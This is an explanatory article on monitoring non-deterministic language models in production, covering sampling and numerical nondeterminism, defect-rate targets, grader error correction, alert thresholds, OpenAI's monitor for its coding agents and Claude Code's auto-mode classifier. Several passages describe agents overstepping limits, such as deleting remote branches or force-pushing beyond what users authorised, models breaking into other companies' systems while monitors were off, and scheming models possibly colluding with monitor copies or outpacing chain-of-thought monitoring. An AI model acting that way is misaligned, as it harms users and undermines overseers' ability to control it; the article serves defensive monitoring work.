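# Monitoring non-deterministic AI models in production: alerts, threshold revision and human control

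## What makes a live AI model non-deterministic, and what does "acceptable behaviour" mean for it?

Monitoring software means collecting data from a running system to find and correct faults. For most software, the data are things like response times, error counts and availability. Machine learning systems need more, because their quality or safety can get worse while they stay available and return technically valid responses, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. In their account, monitoring begins before any data arrive, when a team specifies what behaviour it expects, what it will compare later behaviour with, and what range it will accept.

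Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, make that first step difficult because they are non-deterministic, meaning their output can differ between two runs on the same input. An engineer who tests a tax calculator on one input knows what it will do with that input tomorrow, but one good answer from a language model is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in production, where its outputs reach users or act on real systems.

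A customer-service assistant for an online shop, for example, can respond to a message by looking up the order, asking a question, passing the case to staff or refusing the request. The same message may lead to different actions on different days, for at least three unrelated reasons.

### Sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats.

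Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a support assistant with only four possible next tokens, one for each action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. Softmax gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability towards unlikely tokens when it is high and concentrates it on the likeliest when it is low.

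| Next action | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate to staff | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Refuse the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this assistant refuses the customer in about 19 of every 1,000 identical conversations. Top-p, another common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first three actions remain, with probabilities that add up to 0.981, and the assistant cannot refuse at this step.

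A single draw can have a large effect. If the sampler picks "escalate" instead of "look up", the assistant calls a different tool, gets a different result, and bases everything it writes afterwards on that result.

Developers choose to allow this variation, partly because always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. The variation is also repeatable in principle, because the "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. The same seed gives the same draws if the probabilities are also the same. However, customers of a hosted model may not be able to change the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature or top-p can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October.

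### Numerical differences at temperature zero

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the sampler should add no randomness because it always picks the most likely token. Anthropic's developer documentation says that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

Non-determinism in a live AI model starts with computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round as they calculate. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1, then subtracts 10²⁰, and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

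In text generation, the same request can produce different outputs mainly because the server processes it in batches of different sizes. The server groups requests from different users to process them faster, and the size of the group affects how the software splits up each long sum. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same outputs, but users can't control what others send, so their results depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers blamed the graphics chips instead. These chips run thousands of calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, and the engineers assumed that the additions happened in an unpredictable order too. That explanation is mostly wrong for text generation, since a chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives the same bits every time.

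To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. When the engineers switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. This was one prompt on one model, so the count of 80 is weak evidence about other cases, but the before-and-after comparison shows that changes in the order of addition caused the differences.

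Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect on answers that can be right or wrong. In *Detent*, they gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Because answers flipped in both directions, accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, and a team monitoring only the average would have missed these changes.

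Another hidden influence, besides batching, is that servers save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the next request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, sending requests one at a time to rule out batching effects. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. Runs with reuse on diverged from runs that recomputed everything in 37.4% of tasks when the model's weights had 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the weights were compressed to about four bits, as people often do to save memory. On single-turn mathematics problems, individual answers changed but accuracy showed no detectable net change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect output, especially for models that write long chains of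 reasoning, where an early rounding difference can grow as the text gets longer.

Operators can remove most of this variation if they run the servers themselves, and the resulting slowdown has been shrinking. In January 2026 *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why operators mostly kept deterministic modes for debugging and verification. By November Xin and colleagues had cut the delay per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of ordinary serving, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into both training and serving for its V4 models, with what *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as minimal overhead. However, the documentation page for vLLM, one of the two serving programs, lists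 *Batch Invariance* as a beta feature that operators must switch on, so customers of somebody else's service cannot assume that it is on.

### Changes around the model

The remaining source of variation, after chance and rounding, is change in the assistant's instructions, its data and the questions customers ask. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these changes. For example, the shop may rewrite the instructions, the order database may gain a field, or a holiday sale may bring in customers with different questions.

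New model versions are the clearest case. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several differences from Claude Opus 5 that take effect when a customer changes only the model's name in their code. For example, requests that don't set "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, now run at medium instead of high. The short notes that the model writes between tool calls now arrive with empty text by default, so an application that displays them as progress updates shows no text and reports no error. Faults in the serving software are another case, such as a compiler fault that made some of Anthropic's servers drop likely tokens in 2025.

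### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Suppose the shop fixes the seed, uses deterministic serving and freezes the model version. The same message now always gets the same reply, so engineers can replay a bad conversation exactly and see what went wrong. But this does not improve the quality of the replies. In the mathematics test of Xin and colleagues, the serving program's own deterministic mode produced identical text at every load and scored 93.6%, getting the same problems wrong each time, about 84 in all.

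Nor does a repeatable assistant escape uncertainty about the next customer, who will phrase the question in some way that nobody has tested. A little notation helps. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of requests that are of kind *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the assistant makes a given mistake on a request of that kind. The overall rate of the mistake is

*p* = Σₓ *w*(*x*) · *q*(*x*)

Sampling and rounding can put *q* between 0 and 1 for a given message. If the assistant were perfectly repeatable, *q* would be either 0 or 1 for each exact wording, but *p* would still be a fraction because customers send many wordings and the assistant gets some of them wrong.

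By the same formula, the overall mistake rate can change even when the model hasn't. Suppose 90% of conversations are about tracking orders, and the model makes a mistake in 0.1% of them. The other 10% are about refunds, and it makes a mistake in 3% of those. The overall rate is 0.39%. If refunds rise to 30% of conversations after the holidays, the overall rate rises to 0.97%.

### Behaviour targets

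If a live model will always make some mistakes, "acceptable" has to mean an acceptable rate of mistakes. A behaviour target is a stated limit on how often a defined kind of bad output or action may occur. A usable target specifies the defect, the population of requests, the limit and the time window. For the shop, the target might be that, over any seven days, no more than 1% of conversations in which a customer asks about a refund include the assistant promising one that shop policy does not allow.

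"Unhelpful answers" would be a poor choice of defect because two reviewers would count it differently. If the target covered all conversations, the easy order-tracking ones would lower the defect rate and hide problems with refunds. A quarterly average would hide one terrible Monday, while a single hour may hold too few conversations to give a rate. Setting the limit takes a judgement about the business and its customers that statistics cannot supply.

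Grave defects, such as showing one customer another customer's address, need a limit far below 1% of conversations. For actions like that, Hydari and Iqbal recommend checks that validate the action and its details before it takes effect. A fixed rule in ordinary code can do this without any sampling. Such checks will sometimes have gaps, so a limit on the rate is still needed, but low rates are hard to demonstrate.

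### What a clean test proves

Before launch, the shop's team tests the assistant on 300 refund conversations and finds no wrongful promises. How high could the true rate still be?

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

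(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So with 95% confidence the team can say only that the true rate is below about 1%. With no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to roughly 1.6%, and the team could no longer claim to have shown that it meets its target.

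The 300 conversations need to be independent and drawn at random from the population that the target names. Three hundred runs of one message test only that message, and on a deterministic server they amount to a single trial. If the team writes the conversations itself, it will probably miss the odd phrasings that cause trouble. The result also holds only for the system that the team tested, so a new model version or new instructions put it in doubt.

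### Baseline, drift and alerts

After launch, the team reads 2,000 randomly chosen refund conversations from the first month and finds 8 wrongful promises, a rate of 0.4%. This is consistent with the clean test, because an assistant with a true rate of 0.4% would pass that test about 30% of the time. The team uses the measured 0.4% as its baseline and compares later behaviour with it.

Drift is a change over time in inputs, outputs or their quality relative to the baseline. The rise in refund questions after the holidays was drift in the inputs. A rise in wrongful promises from 0.4% to 1% would be drift in quality. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) asks whether a live system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good, and lists model updates and shifts in prompts, users and document collections among the possible causes.

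A threshold is the value of a measurement at which an alert fires or the system blocks an action. An alert is a message telling a person or another program that this value has been reached. The shop might set its alert threshold at a weekly rate of 0.8%, so that staff hear of trouble before the rate reaches the 1% limit. Anyone who checks the rate every day will eventually see it jump by chance. Sequential tests are designed to account for this.

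Staff cannot read every conversation, so the team adds an automated grader, a model or program that scores another model's outputs, and has it flag any conversation that scores above a second threshold. The grader makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that over 10,000 refund conversations, 100 of which contain a wrongful promise, the results are these:

| | Wrongful promise | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
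| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flagged 198 of the 9,900 acceptable conversations. These are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all acceptable conversations, or 2%. The grader also missed 20 of the 100 wrongful promises. These are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 20%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are bad, in this case 80 of 278, or 29%.

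Acceptable conversations outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even with a 2% false-positive rate, about seven in ten of the grader's flags are wrong. The grader flags 2.8% of conversations when the true defect rate is 1%. A team that compared the raw share of flags with its 1% limit would conclude that the assistant's defect rate was nearly three times the limit.

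## What do teams measure on a live system, and what do the measurements miss?

Engineers call it a silent failure when a system's answers get worse while the service stays fast and returns no errors. Suppose the shop shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30, and the overnight job that should copy the new policy into the assistant's documents fails. The assistant keeps promising refunds to customers who bought goods six weeks ago. The model has not changed, the servers are healthy, and the replies are polite and clear. To detect the fault, the team has to measure something close to its cause, such as the age of the policy document, or close to the harm, such as the number of promised refunds that staff have to refuse.

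### Five layers to monitor

Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers. The signals below are examples of what the shop could watch in each.

| Layer | What it includes | A signal for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Fetching, checking and converting the data that the model will read | Hours since the last successful copy of the returns policy |
| Inference | The path from prepared input to model output | Share of refund answers that contradict the policy text in the prompt |
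| Agent steps | Planning, memory and tool calls | Share of conversations with more than five order lookups |
| Serving infrastructure | Computers, storage and network | Time within which 95% of replies arrive |
| Application | What customers and staff do with the output | Share of refund customers who contact staff again within a week |

With the out-of-date policy, only the signals in the top and bottom rows would change. The inference check would pass, because the assistant's answers agree with the old text in its prompt. Teams whose assistants look up documents before answering therefore need to measure the lookup and the answer separately to tell whether a bad answer came from a missing document, an irrelevant one, or a good one that the model misread.

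Teams need separate measurements of an agent's steps because an agent can reach a good final answer in a bad way. A grader that reads only the reply would pass an assistant that gave the right delivery date after opening another customer's record, or after calling the same tool forty times.

None of the 94 sources in the review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Most concentrate on inference, so a team may see that its model's answers have changed but be unable to trace the change to a failed copying job. Finding the root cause across several components was the most frequently reported difficulty in the review, mentioned by 31 sources.

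The US standards agency NIST instead sorts monitoring by purpose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists six reasons to monitor: to check that the system still does its job, that the service stays up, that people get good and understandable results, that attackers can't abuse the system, that it complies with the rules, and that its wider effects are beneficial. A team could put sensors in all five layers and still serve only one or two of these purposes. The human side came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Participants also complained that there is no accepted standard for what to measure. One said, "It's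 often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

### Where evidence about quality comes from

A server's clock measures response time, but a person or a program has to judge whether the model should have promised a refund. Teams have four main sources of evidence for such judgements, and each has weaknesses.

| Source | Speed | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Minutes | Low | Few users respond, and they can't see every mistake |
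| Delayed outcomes | Days to months | Low once the records are linked | Some outcomes never arrive, and staff change others by stepping in |
| Sampled human review | Hours to days | High | Small samples, and reviewers who disagree |
| Automated graders | Seconds | Low per conversation | Errors that vary with the grader and the kind of defect |

User feedback could be misleading about the shop's defect. A customer who has just been promised a refund is probably pleased and may give the conversation a thumbs-up. The customer complains two weeks later, when staff refuse to pay, and the complaint may go to a different department.

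Delayed outcomes are closer to what the shop cares about, but Naveed and colleagues note that they can arrive late or never, and that corrective action can remove them. If staff spot a doubtful promise and correct it the same day, the shop never learns whether the customer would have relied on it. If the shop decides to honour all such promises, the refusals it was counting disappear, even though the assistant is no more accurate.

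Human review of a random sample avoids most of these problems, but measuring a low rate this way takes a lot of work. Say staff spend about 17 hours a week reading 200 refund conversations, at five minutes each, and find two wrongful promises. The measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be at the shop's 0.4% baseline or more than three times its 1% limit. Reading only suspicious conversations would find more defects per hour, but it would not measure the rate across all traffic. Privacy rules may also limit which conversations staff can open.

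Many teams also measure drift in inputs and outputs by comparing the distribution of this week's messages or answers with a reference period. This takes little effort and no judgement about quality, but the results can mislead. A holiday rush can change the questions without making the answers worse, and answers can become wrong while the distributions stay the same. The latter happens in the returns policy example, where customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, but the correct answer has changed. Specialists call a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs concept drift. Only two of the 94 sources monitor it, while many track drift in inputs or predictions.

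### Correcting for a grader's errors

Teams rely heavily on automated graders because, of the four sources, only they can judge every conversation within seconds. The share of conversations a grader flags can be far from the true rate, so a team has to correct it for the grader's errors.

Two numbers describe those errors. Sensitivity is the share of bad conversations that the grader flags, or one minus the false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. If *p* is the true rate of bad conversations, the flagged rate *f* is made up of correct flags and false ones:

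*f* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

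Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of conversations. The true rate of bad conversations is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 10,000 conversations, about 390 are bad. The grader flags 312 of these and 288 of the 9,610 acceptable ones, for a total of 600.

The raw figure is too high here because this grader's false flags outnumber its missed defects whenever the true rate is below about 13%. Above that point, the flagged rate is too low. Most behaviour targets are far below 13%, so a team with a similar grader will usually see a rate that is too high.

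Suppose the grader's supplier releases an update that lowers specificity to 95%. The assistant hasn't changed and its true error rate is still 3.9%, but the flagged rate rises to about 7.9%. If the team applies its old correction to the new figure, it estimates an error rate of 6.4% and starts looking for a fault in the assistant.

The problem is worse at the rates the shop cares about. At a true rate of 0.4%, the original grader flags 3.3% of conversations. The flagged rate rises to 3.8% if the true rate climbs to 1%, or if the true rate stays at 0.4% and the grader's specificity falls by half a percentage point. The team can't tell which happened from the flagged rate alone. It can protect itself by running every new version of the grader on a fixed set of conversations that people have already labelled, before it compares one week with another.

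### How well can a team know its grader?

The sensitivity and specificity in the formula are themselves estimates. To get them, people label a calibration set, the grader scores the same conversations, and the team counts the disagreements. With *n* graded live conversations, *m*₁ bad conversations in the calibration set and *m*₀ acceptable ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

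[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. Take the grader that flags 6%, with 10,000 live conversations and a calibration set of 50 bad and 200 acceptable ones. The corrected rate is 3.9%, plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. Grading a million conversations instead would barely help, because over 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. If the team labels 2,000 acceptable conversations instead of 200, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points.

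Because the two kinds of label contribute so unequally, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten conversations of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of. The calibration set doesn't need the same share of bad conversations as live traffic, since sensitivity is measured only on bad conversations and specificity only on good ones. But it needs bad conversations that the team found without the grader's help, because the grader's measured sensitivity will be 100% if every bad example is one it flagged.

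*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports real figures from a calibration. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. The specificity is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The researchers then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same throughout.

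Assuming that a grader's error rates stay the same is risky for a team that monitors a changing model. A new version of the assistant may write longer or more confident replies, and the grader may be worse at judging them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one calibration works for several models only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Correcting scores for the grader's errors also becomes unstable when the grader is only slightly better than guessing, because the denominator in the correction is then small. Few teams seem to report any of this uncertainty. One participant in the NIST workshops called recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

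### A grader that nobody had connected to the alarm

Correcting a check's results doesn't help if the check never flags a problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automated checks with a full human reading of transcripts from a deployed food-and-drink ordering agent, set up for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated the test conversations. In one batch, the automated check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the readers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while the readers confirmed 23 separate defects. The 2-of-9 result comes from a very small sample, and its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%.

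The defects got through mostly because of how the evaluation was designed, not because the grader overlooked them. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming an order or keeping track of the cart. But its scoring form had headings only for brand voice, personalisation and understanding the customer's intent, and the model put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check ignored the scores, so none of these notes could have triggered a failure. It was designed to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so some of the 114 may be false alarms.

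Some defects were also hard to see from a single reply. In one test, a customer remembers a dairy allergy mid-conversation and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a grader has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart. Mistakes within one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, were much easier to catch. Of the 30 recurring problems the readers found across all batches, half were in areas the scoring form didn't include, such as keeping track of the cart, handling allergies and recovering from a misunderstanding.

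If a check never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so the correction formula divides by zero and can't estimate the true rate, which could be anything. A team can test whether zero flags is a real result by putting known bad conversations through the whole chain and seeing whether an alert reaches a person.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

Monitoring an agent means judging what it did as well as what it wrote. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole session, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts). The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sorts what it finds by severity. More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

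IT Brief UK reported that by then the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and grave behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden plan. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, which is few enough for people to review each one. Many of those sessions were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

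As with the ordering agent, the zero at the top level is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect scheming. As evidence that it can, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and found others that they hadn't. This is a useful test because the employees' reports didn't depend on the monitor. If they had reported 30 incidents, for example, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below about 10%, but only for incidents that an employee can notice. An agent that hid its behaviour well enough to fool the staff might fool the monitor too, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

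OpenAI uses its own models to monitor its models, and a scheming model might deliberately not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. The researcher argued that the strongest models are, on balance, the best monitors for now, and that several different monitors, including older models, check each session. Also, the misbehaviour that OpenAI mostly sees comes from agents that are too intent on finishing the task, which gives a monitor no obvious reason to conceal it. These arguments are reasonable for the failures that OpenAI has observed but weaker for scheming, because older models from the same company may share the same flaws.

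One alternative is to use a weaker model that people have more reason to trust. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a weak monitor got better at watching a strong agent with more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. Another alternative is outside checks. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test claims that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent running without permission, and that people have grounds to trust them. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI.

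Coverage deserves the most attention of these because it is the easiest to get wrong. OpenAI's monitor does not cover 0.1% of traffic, which amounts to tens of thousands of sessions. These come mainly from custom and local set-ups, so they are not a random sample. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved, and people discovered the problem only afterwards. Even where the monitor does run, it reads a session after the agent has acted. According to IT Brief Australia, a faster version could eventually check actions before they take effect.

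### Does monitoring work?

There is little published evidence on how well monitoring works in live production. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The gap is widest for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Fifty sources deal with it, and 33 of them are the websites of monitoring tools. Some of these sites give usage figures, such as more than 10 billion monitored outputs, but those figures don't measure how many of the bad outputs a tool catches.

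The tools may still work, and their makers may have unpublished tests. But a team that buys one should expect to measure the tool's error rates on its own traffic. Existing evaluations mostly report detection accuracy and speed, and seldom measure whether users were better off.

Agents may become harder to monitor. UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are "poorly understood", and that some of the most useful ones could stop working as AI develops. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on agents continuing to write down reasoning that reflects what they do.

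The institute has since found signs of this decline in its own pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor's sensitivity measured on this year's agent may therefore overstate its sensitivity on next year's, even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

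## How is an alert threshold chosen, and what should crossing it trigger?

An automated grader usually gives each case a score, and the team has to decide how high a score must be before anything happens. Suppose the shop's grader scores refund conversations from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious ones, and that the earlier results for 10,000 conversations came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds would give other results:

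| Flag scores above | Wrongful promises caught, of 100 | Acceptable conversations flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Every row uses the same grader. Lowering the threshold adds flags, some right and some wrong, so there are fewer false negatives and more false positives. Raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the team needs a better grader or more information for the one it has.

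### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, for the five minutes someone at the shop spends reading a perfectly good conversation. If a missed promise counts as 10 units, the mistakes in the three rows total 1,040, 398 and 520 units, so 0.5 is the best of these thresholds. If it counts as 99 units, the totals are 1,485, 2,178 and 4,970, so 0.3 is best.

The same reasoning works for one conversation at a time. Let *r* be the probability that the conversation is bad, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − *r*) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the conversation is acceptable. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *r* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

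*r* × C_FN > (1 − *r*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*r* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the shop should flag a conversation even when it is 98% likely to be fine.

This version of the rule leaves out any gains or losses from correct decisions. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) includes them in an example about card payments. A bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. The shop could likewise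 set a lower threshold for conversations about expensive orders.

The rule requires a probability, and a grader's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the conversations that score 0.4 are bad. The shop's grader is far from calibrated. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 flags another 15 wrongful promises and 792 acceptable conversations, so only about 2% of the conversations that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are bad. The team can instead label a sample of conversations from each band of scores and apply the rule to the share that are bad.

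Another option is to search labelled data for the threshold with the lowest total cost. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, does this with records of 1,000 loan applicants, where accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. On applicants the model had not seen, the default threshold of 50% gave a total cost of 209. The search produced a threshold of 3%, which cut the cost to 143. The formula would have given 1/6, or about 17%, so the model's scores were probably poorly calibrated, although chance may also have contributed in such a small dataset. When the search reused the model's training data, it produced a threshold of 25%, so a team should set its threshold on cases that were not used to train the model.

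### When people have to check the flags

The cost rule treats each decision as independent, but reviewers have limited time. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, treat this as a separate problem, in which the team has to pick the best *K* cases. If the shop's staff can read 40 conversations a day, they should read the 40 most likely to be bad, and the threshold is the fortieth conversation's score. The cost rule is still useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ. If the forty-first conversation has a 5% chance of being bad and the rule sets the threshold at 1%, reading more conversations would be worth the expense.

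A correct flag also costs something if a person has to check it. OpenAI took this into account when it built an automated code reviewer, a model that reads proposed changes to software and comments on suspected bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, subtract the cost of checking from the expected benefit of each comment. If *V* is that cost and *S* is what a real find saves, the reviewer should comment when

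*r* > (*V* + C_FP) / (*S* + C_FP)

If checking an alert takes 5 minutes, a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of harm, and catching a real problem saves an hour, an alert is worth raising when the probability that the problem is real exceeds 10/65, or about 15%. If checking took no time, the threshold would be about 8%. OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

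### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission first. In auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design and gives the classifier's error rates.

Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. Most others, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, a reasoning stage examines the same material more carefully and makes the final decision.

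Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one such incident, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the remote server.

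| | False-positive rate, real actions | Missed, real overeager actions | Missed, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only what the fast filter has flagged, so it can cancel flags but can't add them. This means it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate. The published figures imply that it cancels about 95% of the incorrect flags and about 11% of the correct ones.

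In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

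It did find that the classifier's input affects its errors. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at recognising overeager behaviour. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

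### How much do 52 cases settle?

The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 overeager actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-positive rate is much more certain because it comes from about 40 false positives in 10,000 cases, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 52 cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

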